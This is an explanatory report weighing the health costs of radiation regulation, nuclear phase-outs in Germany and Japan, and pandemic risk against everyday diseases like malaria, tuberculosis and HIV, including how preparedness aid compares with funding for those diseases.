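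The scientific argument is about doses whose effects are too small for most studies to detect. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, so a group of 10,000 would normally have roughly 2,000 such deaths. If each person received one rem, the linear model would predict about six more, but chance alone commonly moves the total by 40 either way. To detect the effect, researchers would need to follow around two million people and know the normal cancer rate exactly.

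Critics of the model point out that cells repair damaged DNA and may adapt to low doses, so extrapolating in a straight line from atomic-bomb survivors could overstate the risk. Some also argue that small doses are beneficial. In 2021 the NRC rejected three petitions based on that claim because no major scientific body supported it as a basis for regulation. The 2026 proposal also rejects a safe threshold, citing an analysis that found any threshold is no higher than 1 rem, well below the 5 rem that workers may receive each year.

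Large studies of nuclear workers offer the most direct evidence, and their published results support a linear relationship between dose and risk for some cancers even at low doses, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). One study of more than 300,000 workers in France, Britain and the United States found that deaths from solid cancers rose by about 52% per gray (about 100 rem for this kind of radiation). At that rate, 10 rem over a career would raise a worker's risk of dying from a solid cancer by about 5%, from the usual 20% to about 21%. That is somewhat more than the NRC's coefficient implies. However, the study lacked direct data on smoking, and many of the workers received higher doses than is usual today. The evidence favours the linear model over a threshold, but doesn't exclude a lower risk than the model predicts at the very smallest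 doses.

One can accept the model and still object to how plants apply ALARA. The NRC argues that inspectors and plants have come to expect every available reduction, "without a reasonable stopping point", and that the expense may do more harm than the radiation by discouraging nuclear power. The American Nuclear Society has made the same complaint. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* counters that the agency confirmed the science while weakening the principle based on it. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist who generally favours the new approach, told Nuclear News that 0.5 rem is too high a threshold for individual monitoring and that extending the annual limit makes little sense without a lifetime limit.

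The proposal would also raise the level of routine releases at which a plant must consider corrective action, from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year for a member of the public. The NRC estimates that 70 years of exposure at the higher level would cause fatal cancer in 0.09% of the people exposed, compared with 0.04% at the lower level.

The NRC estimates that the whole package would save industry and regulators about $10.5 million a year. At the 2014 price of $5,200 per person-rem, an increase of about 2,000 person-rem a year across everyone exposed would cancel that gain, and a smaller increase would be enough if the price were adjusted for inflation. An increase of 2,000 person-rem would be expected to cause slightly more than one death a year. Amir Bahadori, another health physicist, told Nuclear News that the savings are so small that they would vanish if workers asked for higher pay. The NRC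 took comments until 31 August and plans to publish the final rule on 17 February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

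## Did closing reactors after an accident save lives?

A government that doesn't trust estimates of accident risk can close its reactors. This removes most of a small chance of disaster, but people still need the electricity, and if coal plants supply it, air pollution kills more people every year. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany took eight of its seventeen reactors offline within days and closed the last ones in April 2023. Japan had stopped all of its reactors by May 2012. The available evidence suggests that these closures caused more deaths than they prevented, unless they averted accidents far deadlier than any so far.

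### What replaced Germany's reactors

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated how the closure of ten reactors between 2011 and 2017 changed the output of other power plants. They trained a random forest, a statistical method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on about 4.5 million hourly observations to predict each plant's output from electricity demand, weather, fuel costs and the availability of other plants. They then predicted output for every hour from 2010 to 2017, once with the closures and once with the closed reactors still running at about 80% of capacity. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of the closures.

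Nuclear output was lower by an average of 53 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 TWh of that, imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, and lignite (a dirtier coal) replaced most of the rest. Jarvis and colleagues combined each plant's emission rates with published estimates of the harm from its pollution to estimate about 1,100 additional deaths a year. They valued these deaths at $8.7 billion, out of a total cost of about $12 billion that also included climate damage and more expensive generation.

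The death toll is less certain than the hourly detail suggests. When the researchers checked their estimate using readings from air monitors near the plants instead of reported emissions, it fell to roughly 540 deaths a year, valued at $4.3 billion. They prefer the higher figure because the check covered fewer pollutants and only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant. In the journal version, which uses data up to 2019, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) put the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

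Supporters of the phase-out reply that it encouraged investment in renewables, which could fill the gap. Jarvis and colleagues tested this by assuming that, without the closures, Germany would have produced 30 TWh a year less renewable power by 2017. The yearly cost of the closures fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. But the extra renewables in this test build up gradually and replace only about 5 TWh of fossil power a year on average, so the test leaves out most of their effect after 2017. However, if the reactors had stayed open, new wind farms could have replaced coal instead of nuclear power. The model can't be used to predict whether voters would have paid for as many wind farms in that case, because that is a political question.

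German coal generation fell by more than half between 2010 and 2024, so the estimate of 1,100 deaths a year should not be applied to every year since 2011. The fall doesn't show that the closures were harmless, because coal use could have fallen faster with the reactors running. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, by the campaign group WePlanet, estimates 19,200 premature deaths between 2011 and 2023, assuming that coal replaced 98% of the lost output. Jarvis and colleagues found a much smaller share for coal, and the assumption is hardest to defend for the later years. Brussels Signal's *Former German finance minister claims nuclear phase-out has not harmed the country* (2026) still cites the 19,200 figure against the minister's claim.

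### Cold homes in Japan and small babies in Kentucky

In Japan, the closures also harmed people by making electricity more expensive. Utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, and prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. The increases were larger in regions that had relied more on reactors. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) used these differences to estimate how much households cut their electricity use as prices rose, and how many more people died in very cold weather as a result. It found about 1,280 additional deaths in the 21 largest cities between 2011 and 2014. Those cities hold 28% of the population, so the national total would be about 4,600 if the rest of the country responded in the same way.

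The government had also asked people to save electricity, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of prices. But it made that request partly because the reactors had stopped, so some of those deaths would still be due to the closures. These deaths are separate from any caused by pollution from the replacement fuel.

An older American case gives more direct evidence on coal smoke. After Three Mile Island, stricter safety rules led the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, to shut its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah nuclear plants in 1985 for several years. Coal plants replaced almost all the lost power, with about a quarter of it coming from the Paradise plant in Kentucky. The economist Edson Severnini compared babies born near the coal plants in the 18 months before and after the shutdown. Eagle News' *Surge in coal pollution led to smaller newborns* reports that average birth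 weight fell by about 134 grams in the most polluted counties. Babies born near coal plants that had not changed their output were no smaller, according to Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*, so a region-wide cause is less likely.

Beate Ritz, an epidemiologist, told Science News that the drop in birth weight was comparable to the effect of a pregnant woman smoking a pack a day. Particle levels near Paradise were within the legal limit at the time. Severnini measured birth weight, not deaths, so the result can't be added to the German and Japanese totals, but it shows harm that death counts don't include.

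### How many people the accidents killed

Most of the deaths linked to the Fukushima accident came from the evacuation. Japan certifies a death as "disaster-related" when the strain of a disaster or evacuation fatally worsens someone's illness or injury. By the end of 2025, the earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident had together caused 3,810 such deaths, according to Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026). Japan's Reconstruction Agency counts 2,350 of them in Fukushima Prefecture, and 90% of those people were over 65.

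Some of Fukushima's related deaths would have occurred even without the nuclear accident. In the neighbouring prefectures of Miyagi and Iwate, the earthquake and tsunami directly killed about 14,200 people, and officials certified another 1,404 related deaths, or about one for every ten. The direct death toll in Fukushima was about 1,600, so the same ratio would give 160 related deaths. This crude comparison leaves nearly 2,200 attributable to the nuclear accident. The true number could be quite different, because *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* notes that local committees lack uniform standards and sometimes certify deaths without a medical evaluation.

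The evidence from hospitals is clearer. Staff had no plans for a large release of radioactive material, and buses took seriously ill patients away without the care they needed. *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* reports that more than 50 patients died during or soon after the evacuation, of causes such as hypothermia and kidney failure, and that none had received an excessive radiation dose. *Public health after a nuclear disaster* describes a study of 1,215 elderly residents of care facilities, which found that those who moved had 3.37 times the mortality risk of those who stayed (uncertainty range 1.66 to 6.81).

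These deaths should be counted among the harms of keeping reactors open, since there would have been no evacuation without the accident. But a meltdown does not have to cause this many deaths. If hospitals and care homes had sheltered their patients until they could move them safely, many would probably have lived longer.

Estimates of Chernobyl's death toll vary far more. Two workers died on the night of the explosion in 1986, and 28 people died of acute radiation sickness within months. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and three governments, estimated that radiation could eventually kill up to 4,000 of the 600,000 most exposed people. The epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues estimated in 2006 that the accident would cause about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. Greenpeace put the total at about 93,000.

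Much of the gap arises because the estimates cover different populations. Under the linear no-threshold model, including hundreds of millions of people with tiny doses adds thousands of deaths. UN scientists have estimated the worldwide dose at about 60 million person-rem, which implies about 35,000 deaths at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's risk of 0.00058 deaths per person-rem. If such small doses are harmless, most of those deaths would not occur.

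### Deaths per unit of electricity

Dividing deaths by electricity produced makes large and small energy sources comparable. These are the rates from Our World in Data's *Death rates per unit of electricity production* (2020) and its later updates.

| Source | Deaths per TWh |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The death rates for coal and gas are mostly modelled deaths from air pollution, while those for wind and solar come from a database of accidents. The fossil-fuel rates are based on modern European plants with pollution controls, according to Wikimedia Commons' *2021 Death rates, by energy source*, so they are probably too low for much of the world. Our World in Data made its own adjustment for nuclear power because one of the two underlying studies predates Fukushima and the other leaves out Chernobyl. The differences between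 nuclear, wind and solar are too small to be meaningful.

The gap between nuclear power and fossil fuels is much more certain. The world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 TWh, so a rate of 0.03 deaths per TWh implies about 3,000 deaths. Adding 35,000 deaths for Chernobyl would raise the rate to about 0.4, still only a seventh of the rate for gas. Nuclear power would match coal's rate only if it had killed nearly 2.5 million people.

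However, these are historical averages, and the nuclear average depends almost entirely on two accidents. The same calculation in 1985 would have given a rate close to zero. Coal deaths occur every year across thousands of plants, so their past rate is a reasonable guide to next year's. A few decades of reactor operation are a much weaker guide to the worst possible accident. At Fukushima, the wind carried most of the radioactive material out to sea. In a worst-case scenario prepared for Japan's prime minister in March 2011, people would have left areas up to 250 kilometres away, including parts of Tokyo.

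### How likely would an accident have to be?

Suppose closing ten reactors leads to 1,100 pollution deaths a year and removes all risk of an accident. The closure saves lives overall only if the yearly chance of an accident, multiplied by the deaths it would cause, is more than 1,100.

| Deaths in one accident | Yearly chance needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 2,200 (rough figure for Fukushima) | 1 in 2 |
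| 16,000 (Cardis's estimate for Chernobyl) | 1 in 15 |
| 35,000 (Chernobyl, worldwide linear model) | 1 in 32 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 91 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 909 |

The world has had three serious nuclear accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years, which implies that ten reactors have roughly a 1 in 670 chance of one each year. At that rate, if the closures caused 1,100 pollution deaths a year, an accident would have to kill about 730,000 people for the closures to prevent as many deaths on average as they caused. If they caused 540 a year, it would still have to kill about 360,000.

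A government might reasonably give extra weight to deaths that come all at once. To justify the closures by the risk of an accident that killed 35,000 people, it would have to count each of those deaths about 21 times as heavily as a pollution death. Farmer's steep line for reactor accidents, if extended to single deaths, would give them even more weight, but that would make 35,000 deaths in one accident as bad as about 6.5 million separate ones, which few people would accept.

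Death counts also leave out much of the damage from an accident. About 18,000 people live in eleven Fukushima municipalities that residents had to leave, 20% of the pre-disaster population, according to Asia News Network's *Reopened municipalities in Japan's Fukushima lure new residents* (2026). Evacuation orders once covered 12% of the prefecture's land and still cover 2.2%, according to Fukushima Prefecture.

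Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely a nuclear accident would have to be for Germany's phase-out to be worth its cost. They assumed that Germany would otherwise have closed its reactors ten years later, so the phase-out would affect electricity production for 21 years. At $12 billion a year, it would cost about $250 billion. The highest estimate they cite for the cost of the Fukushima accident is $750 billion, which includes compensation and cleanup. An accident that costly would need a 33% chance of happening in those 21 years to justify the phase-out.

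Running seventeen reactors for ten more years would add 170 reactor-years. At the world's historical rate, the chance of a serious accident in that time is about 2.5%, far below the break-even chance of 33%. With the lowest cost in the journal version, €3 billion a year, the break-even chance falls to about 10%, only four times the chance at the historical rate. The case against the closures is therefore weaker when measured in money than in deaths, because Fukushima destroyed far more property and livelihoods than lives.

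Critics also say that such studies ignore nuclear waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. Jarvis and colleagues do include waste, valuing it and accident risk together at $3 per megawatt-hour (a millionth of a TWh), so the closures save about $0.2 billion a year. At ten times that price, the saving is about $2 billion, still well below their estimate of the cost. Germany also needs a permanent store for its existing waste, whether or not its reactors run for another decade.

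They assign no monetary cost to the spread of nuclear weapons. This probably matters little for Germany, which already had the technology and has promised not to build nuclear weapons. It would matter more in a country deciding whether to build its first enrichment plant, since the same equipment can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb.

The phase-out was popular despite the harm it caused. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported it. Deschenes (2022) suggests in *Out of phase* that people find a reactor accident easier to picture than deaths from air pollution, which doctors can rarely trace to a particular power plant.

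## How do expected deaths from pandemics compare with deaths from everyday disease?

Health officials can easily overlook rare disasters, the opposite of the mistake Germany's voters made, because health statistics don't include pandemics that haven't begun. To compare the risk of a pandemic with everyday disease, an analyst has to convert it into an average number of deaths per year.

Tuberculosis, malaria and HIV together kill about 2.3 million people a year. Tuberculosis killed about 1.13 million people in 2025 (Shetty, *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*, 2026). Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 in 2024 (WHO, *World malaria report 2025*, 2025). HIV killed an estimated 570,000 in 2025, with a range of 430,000 to 780,000 (UNAIDS, *Global HIV & AIDS statistics*, 2026).

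### Turning past pandemics into a yearly toll

*Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2018) makes this conversion for influenza. It measures severity in deaths per 10,000 people worldwide. At the 2015 population of 7.35 billion, one death per 10,000 is 735,000 deaths. The paper divides pandemics into two classes.

| | Moderately severe (under 10 per 10,000) | Severe (over 10 per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
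| Chance per year | 2% | 1.6% |
| Average severity | 2.5 per 10,000 (1.8 million deaths) | 58 per 10,000 (43 million deaths) |
| Expected deaths per year | 37,000 | 680,000 |

For severe pandemics, the last row is 0.016 × 58 × 735,000, or about 680,000 deaths a year. The two classes together total roughly 720,000, with a range of 430,000 to 1 million. That is more than the number of deaths from malaria and fewer than from tuberculosis. Severe pandemics account for about 95% of the total, even though one begins only every 63 years on average.

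The historical record alone cannot support figures that exact. Fan and colleagues list seven influenza pandemics between 1700 and 2000 with usable death tolls. Six killed between 3 and 8 people in every 10,000, while the 1918 pandemic killed between 110 and 270. Averaging all seven over the three centuries and scaling to the 2015 population gives 350,000 to 750,000 deaths a year. Without 1918, the average is at most about 91,000. The 1918 pandemic therefore accounts for at least three-quarters of the average, and estimates of its death toll range from 20 million to 50 million or more.

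Insurers have the same trouble with floods and earthquakes, and they deal with it by fitting an exceedance curve. For each level of severity, the curve gives the chance that an event at least that bad will begin in a given year. The area under it is the expected yearly loss. Fan and colleagues fitted theirs to an insurance model of influenza in the United States:

r(s) = (1 + 5.4s)^(−4/3)

Here s is the number of American deaths per 10,000 people, and r(s) is the yearly chance of a pandemic at least that severe. For a modern repeat of 1918, s is about 8.8, which gives a yearly chance of 0.57%, or about once in 175 years. The paper compares this curve with an exponential one, whose tail thins out much faster.

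| American deaths per 10,000 | Approximate deaths worldwide | Fitted curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | over 7 million | once in 63 years | once in 10 years |
| 8.8 | 21 to 33 million | once in 175 years | once in 150 years |
| 30 | perhaps 100 million | once in 875 years | once in 27 million years |

The curves give similar frequencies for a repeat of 1918 but very different ones for anything much worse. The insurance model puts the worst case in the table at once in 1,000 years, which favours the fitted curve, but this is another model's estimate rather than an observation. On the fitted curve, pandemics at least that bad happen about once in nine centuries and account for about half of the expected deaths from all severe pandemics. Three centuries of records are too short to confirm or refute that frequency.

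*Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, an online analysis of past epidemics, finds almost the same concentration of risk. It attributes 94% of expected deaths, as a share of population, to epidemics that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, the threshold Fan and colleagues use for "severe".

### The $500 billion estimate

Earlier economic studies mostly counted lost income and estimated the average loss from influenza pandemics at about $80 billion a year. Fan and colleagues also counted the value of the lives lost. They set the value of a statistical life at about 70 years of average income in the poorest countries, rising with income to 160 years in the richest. They estimated a total loss of about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of world income.

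That works out to roughly $700,000 per death, a small fraction of the $14.2 million the US Department of Transportation now uses to value a prevented death, because most of the deaths would occur in poorer countries. High-income countries would have only 28,000 of the 720,000 deaths. The expected loss is a little over 0.3% of income in high-income countries and 1.6% in lower-middle-income ones.

Campaigners soon began citing the number. Gavin Yamey, a professor of global health, used it in Center for Policy Impact's *Penny-wise, pandemic-foolish* (2018) to argue that the United States should not let $600 million for fighting outbreaks abroad lapse. He wrote that saving money on prevention was short-sighted when losses exceeded $500 billion a year. But the size of a loss does not show how much of it a programme would prevent. That gap in the argument is fairly harmless here, since preventing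 only 0.12% of one year's expected loss would cover the $600 million, but it matters more for larger requests.

### A higher estimate after COVID-19

*Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, gives a much higher figure of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics, slightly more than from malaria, tuberculosis and HIV together. Ebola and similar fevers add 26,000. These are averages over 100,000 simulations of the next year, in which viruses may jump from animals to people and spread along travel routes while governments respond with vaccines and restrictions. The paper appears in the fourth edition of *Disease Control Priorities*, a reference work on which health measures countries should pay for first.

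The new estimate is higher partly because the model includes coronaviruses, while Fan and colleagues covered only influenza. But influenza contributes nearly twice as much to the new total as coronaviruses do, so its share alone must be around 1.6 million, more than double Fan's estimate of 720,000. An earlier model by Madhav and others produced a figure substantially below Fan's. Careful modellers have therefore produced estimates of much the same risk that differ by a factor of more than two, and the true uncertainty is probably wider.

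Madhav and colleagues estimate a 2–3% chance each year of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of at least one such pandemic in y years is 1 − (1 − p)^y. A yearly chance of 2.2% gives 20% over a decade, the same figure that *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, the volume's opening chapter by Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues, gives.

These figures also suggest that most of the 2.5 million deaths come from pandemics much deadlier than COVID-19, which directly killed 11 to 12 million people in 2020 and 2021. A pandemic of that size with a 2–3% chance of occurring each year would average 220,000 to 360,000 deaths a year. Even if smaller epidemics added another 500,000, pandemics at least as bad as COVID-19 would have to kill 67 to 100 million people on average to account for the remaining 2 million. This is a rough inference from the headline numbers, but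 milder pandemics are unlikely to account for most of the total.

The model is least reliable for those very large pandemics. Madhav and colleagues point out that governments might impose much harsher controls than the model assumes, which would save lives, or that societies might collapse, which would cause far more deaths. They call their total a lower bound because it leaves out laboratory accidents, deliberate attacks and pathogens unknown to science. Those omissions lower the total, but the model could still overstate the risks it does cover.

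Forecasters can get a little more evidence from outbreaks that nearly became pandemics, as reactor regulators do from near misses. The forecast in Asterisk's *What Comes After COVID* also counts new, potentially lethal pathogens that spread between people before dying out. But more of these are recorded in recent decades, probably because surveillance used to be worse.

### The Leeds critique

REPPARE, a research project at the University of Leeds, disputes the case for spending on pandemic preparedness (surveillance, stockpiles, laboratories and plans). The Brownstone Institute, an American think tank opposed to COVID-19 lockdowns, funded the work. The institute's views are a reason to read the work carefully, but several of its points are sound.

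*The Cost of Pandemic Preparedness* (Brown, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compares estimates of what preparedness would cost. WHO and the World Bank estimated a need of $31.1 billion a year. A panel for the G20 group of large economies asked for $171 billion over five years, or about $34 billion a year, and the consultancy McKinsey for $357 billion over ten, or about $36 billion a year. The similarity of these figures is weak evidence that any of them is right, because the official reports draw on McKinsey's work and on one another. Governments also report poorly on what they already spend, and have no common definition of what counts as preparedness.

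The second complaint is about the estimated returns on preparedness spending. McKinsey assumes a COVID-sized epidemic every 50 years and concludes that preparedness is worth its cost even if it prevents only part of the damage. Brown and colleagues consider such baselines crude and say the reports neglect wider economic effects and other diseases. On Fan's figures, spending $31.1 billion a year would break even if it cut the expected loss by about 6%. That reduction seems modest, but nobody has measured whether the proposed package would achieve it.

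Their third objection is opportunity cost. The requests amount to between 25% and 55% of all foreign aid for health, and Brown and colleagues fear that donors would take the money from diseases with a larger known toll. Suppose, for illustration, that extra spending on tuberculosis would save one life per $10,000. An extra $1 billion would then save 100,000 lives. To save as many, $1 billion a year for preparedness would have to cut expected pandemic deaths by 14% on Fan's estimate, or by 4% on Madhav's. Preparedness would also prevent economic damage, which this comparison leaves out.

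Sharma and colleagues, who support preparedness, acknowledge that there are few economic evaluations, and they rank many of their proposed measures by expert opinion. They cite an estimate of $20–30 billion a year for preventing viruses from jumping from animals to people, but say the right amount is hard to determine because it is uncertain whether the measures work. They respond that the potential cost of doing nothing is very large, and that countries should prioritize measures that are useful even without a pandemic, such as good ventilation.

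### Which objections survive COVID-19?

Brown and colleagues call the requests disproportionate to "an unknown future disease burden". COVID-19 weakens that argument considerably. WHO estimates that 2020 and 2021 had 14.8 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. That is 7.4 million a year, over three times the current toll of malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. The next pandemic's toll is unknown, but zero would be a much worse guess than either of the published averages.

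The objection about opportunity cost is stronger in Africa. Sub-Saharan Africa had about 11 excess deaths per 10,000 people over those two years, or roughly 1.4 million. Governments there reported only about an eighth of that number as COVID-19 deaths, so comparisons that use reported deaths greatly understate the pandemic's toll. Still, 1.4 million is only slightly more than the number of people malaria kills worldwide in two years, mostly in Africa. Malaria also returns every year and kills mainly young children, who lose more years of life. But in Fan's estimate, about 70% of expected deaths would be in low- and lower-middle-income countries. People in those countries would suffer most from a diversion of aid, and also from a failure to prepare for pandemics.

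COVID-19 did not settle the dispute over the returns on preparedness spending. In Australia, Japan and New Zealand, fewer people died in 2020 and 2021 than expected from earlier trends, while the United States had 28 excess deaths per 10,000 people. Government and public responses clearly mattered. But those three countries are islands that could close their borders, and the comparison doesn't show how much any earlier spending on preparedness helped. The pandemic showed how large the losses can be but very little about the cost of avoiding them, so the complaint about unreliable cost estimates still stands.

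### What a ranking by last year's deaths leaves out

Burden-based priority setting ranks diseases by the deaths they cause now, or by the healthy years people lose to them, and gives the most harmful ones priority for funding. This works well for harms that change slowly, but it underestimates pandemic risk before an outbreak and overestimates it during one. Using deaths in 2019 would have put the burden of COVID-19 at practically zero, and using deaths in 2021 would have put it far above its long-run average.

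The method can also mislead officials about a disease they are successfully controlling. WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) estimates that control measures prevented about a million malaria deaths in 2024. The 610,000 deaths do not include these, so the ranking understates how many people would die if the spending stopped. Yamey and colleagues found 75 past resurgences of malaria, most of them after countries had brought the disease under control and then cut their programmes.

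Fan and colleagues propose ranking both malaria and pandemics by expected loss instead. *Disease Control Priorities* goes further and gives officials the whole exceedance curve, which shows the chance of exceeding each death toll over 5, 10 and 25 years, as planners already have for floods. A blog post, *Potential Additions to the Global Burden of Disease Study* (2016), suggests the simplest correction, adding a line for pandemics to the standard international tables of disease burden. It multiplies a 3% yearly chance by 62 million deaths and 49.58 remaining years of life per victim to get an expected loss of 92 million years of life annually.

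That extra line would look as reliable as the one for tuberculosis, although a small change to the assumed tail could double it. Pandemics would rank below tuberculosis at 720,000 deaths a year and far above it at 2.5 million. Even with a better ranking of harms, a ministry that wants to save the most lives would still need to know how many deaths the next million dollars would prevent in each programme. It can estimate this from patients' records for tuberculosis drugs, but mostly cannot estimate it for pandemic preparedness.

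## Has money for pandemic preparedness come at the expense of malaria, HIV and tuberculosis?

Preparedness has mostly not taken money from malaria, HIV and tuberculosis so far, because donors have never spent much on it. The Leeds researchers feared that it would draw aid away from diseases with a larger known toll, and outbreak spending has done that in a few documented cases. But donors spent the large sums on epidemics that had already begun, and those epidemics damaged ordinary health care more by keeping staff and patients out of clinics than by diverting aid.

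Donors gave $0.18 billion for epidemic and pandemic preparedness and response in 2013 and $0.48 billion in 2017, according to figures cited in *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Micah, Bhangdia and colleagues, 2023). In 2017, low- and middle-income countries spent $20.2 billion on HIV, $10.9 billion on tuberculosis and $5.1 billion on malaria, counting both aid and their own money (*Health sector spending and spending on HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis, and malaria*). Moving all the 2017 preparedness and response aid to the three diseases would have raised spending on them by about 1.3%.

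Aid for HIV did fall by 1.4% a year between 2010 and 2016, while total health aid grew by 1.8% a year, according to *Evolution and patterns of global health financing 1995–2014*. But the decline began before the Ebola epidemic of 2014, and the $0.3 billion increase in preparedness funding between 2013 and 2017 was less than 1% of all health aid. These totals don't show what donors would otherwise have done with the money, so records from a single country during an outbreak are a better test.

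### Who paid for the Ebola response in Sierra Leone?

Health workers identified Sierra Leone's first Ebola case in May 2014, and the disease killed 3,956 people there in under two years. Mayhew, Doyle and colleagues (*Did aid to the Ebola crisis divert aid*, 2024) checked whether donors paid for the response by cutting aid for reproductive, maternal and newborn health. They searched donors' reports to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for terms such as "Ebola" and read the matching records to remove irrelevant ones. They then used a standard formula to estimate how much other aid served women and newborns. The formula counts a share of malaria and HIV aid, so the result is indirect evidence about those diseases too.

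Total aid to Sierra Leone rose from $484 million in 2013 to about $1 billion in 2015, including $384 million for Ebola. Aid for women and newborns stayed at $42 million a year. Britain, the largest donor, halved its aid for women and newborns in 2014, from about $18 million to $9 million, while giving $189 million for Ebola. Other donors covered the gap. In 2016 Britain gave $37 million for women and newborns, which roughly made up for its shortfall over the previous two years.

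This is good evidence that the Ebola money was mostly new, though aid for women and newborns might have grown without the epidemic.

### Panic and neglect

Aid for outbreaks surges after people start dying and falls once the danger seems to have passed, a pattern researchers call the cycle of panic and neglect. The table combines the figures from Micah and Mayhew with totals from *Tracking development assistance for health, 1990–2030* (Apeagyei, Bisignano and colleagues, 2025). The last row is approximate because it combines two studies that adjust for inflation differently.

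| | Before | Peak | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness and response aid, worldwide | $0.18 billion (2013) | $1.01 billion (2015) | $0.48 billion (2017) |
| Ebola aid to Sierra Leone | none (2013) | $384 million (2015) | $20 million (2019) |
| All health aid, worldwide | $43 billion (2019) | $80 billion (2021) | $50 billion (2024) |

The neglect was not complete, since worldwide preparedness and response aid in 2017 was still more than twice its 2013 level.

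*Financing the Pandemic Cycle* (Fan, Kim and colleagues, 2024) attributes underinvestment partly to time preference, the tendency to value immediate rewards over later benefits. A minister who pays for a laboratory in a year without an outbreak may have no visible result to show for it. Containing an outbreak also benefits every country, so each has a reason to let others pay. During an epidemic these incentives reverse, but by then the money mostly has to go on treatment and emergency supplies. In 2020 and 2021 donors gave poorer countries $37.8 billion for the health response to COVID-19, 21 times the $1.8 billion they gave for preparedness.

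A panel for the G20 recommended $15 billion a year in additional aid for preparedness. Micah and colleagues calculate that preparedness received 12.2% of the target, but they compare two years of spending with one year's target. Against the target for both years, the share was about 6%.

The COVID-19 response took some money from other diseases. Apeagyei and colleagues describe the surge in funding as a mixture of new and repurposed funds, but don't give the proportions. *Impact of COVID-19 on the neglected tropical diseases*, a review of 102 publications, reports that COVID-19 research used funds meant for tropical infections that already attracted little investment. These diversions came from responding to a pandemic, and better preparedness might have reduced them.

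### The care that patients lost

Sierra Leone's estimated maternal deaths rose from 857 per 100,000 live births in 2008 to 1,120 in 2017, even though aid for mothers held steady. During the Ebola epidemic, health visits for anything else plummeted, and many health workers were unable or unwilling to provide routine care. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that the modest changes in aid cannot explain such a severe decline in maternal health.

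Patients with malaria, HIV and tuberculosis also lost care during the Ebola epidemic. Parpia and colleagues estimated in 2016 that a 50% reduction in access to health care caused about 10,600 additional deaths from the three diseases in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Ebola killed about 11,300 people. The estimate comes from a model, but it suggests that lost care may have killed nearly as many people as Ebola did.

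Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the modelling study *Potential impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on HIV, tuberculosis, and malaria* estimated that deaths over five years could rise by up to 10% for HIV, 20% for tuberculosis and 36% for malaria in places where these diseases were common. The main danger was interrupted drug treatment for HIV patients and late diagnosis for tuberculosis patients.

The damage that followed was serious, though apparently smaller than in the worst scenarios. WHO estimated that malaria killed 69,000 more people in 2020 than in 2019, a rise of about 12%, and attributed roughly two-thirds of the increase to disrupted services. Reported new tuberculosis diagnoses fell from 7.1 million to 5.8 million. Many of the 1.3 million people missing from that count probably had the disease without knowing it and could infect others.

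A malaria programme can benefit from pandemic preparedness even if it receives none of the money, because health workers who stop an outbreak early can go on treating malaria.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 the United States cancelled most of the work of its aid agency, USAID, and other large donors also announced cuts. In July, Apeagyei and colleagues estimated that global health aid would fall by 22% that year. The fall turned out to be 12%, with another 5% in 2026, according to Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026). The newer figures imply that the United States gave about $8 billion in 2025, rather than the $4.8 billion Apeagyei and colleagues had expected.

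The OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) is bleaker. It projects that health aid will fall by 29–46% between 2024 and 2026, with cuts of 60% for malaria and 57% for tuberculosis. The OECD's figures cover aid that its donor governments give directly, while Think Global Health's total also includes money from foundations and development banks, some of which increased their giving.

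Preparedness suffered in the same period. Low-income countries get almost 80% of their preparedness money from abroad, so they have little of their own to use if foreign funding falls. The Pandemic Fund, which donors set up in 2022 to pay for laboratories, surveillance and training in poorer countries, had raised about $2 billion by the end of 2024. The Independent Panel's *Financing pandemic prevention, preparedness and response* (2025) estimates that an extra $10–15 billion of international money is needed each year, so the fund had raised less than three months' worth. The Global Fund, the main international financier of programmes against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, also fell well short of its target at its latest replenishment, the fundraising round it holds every three years.

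| | Asked for | Pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic Fund, two years from mid-2025 | $2 billion | $1 billion by May 2025 |
| Global Fund, 2027–2029 | $18 billion | $11.34 billion at its November 2025 summit |

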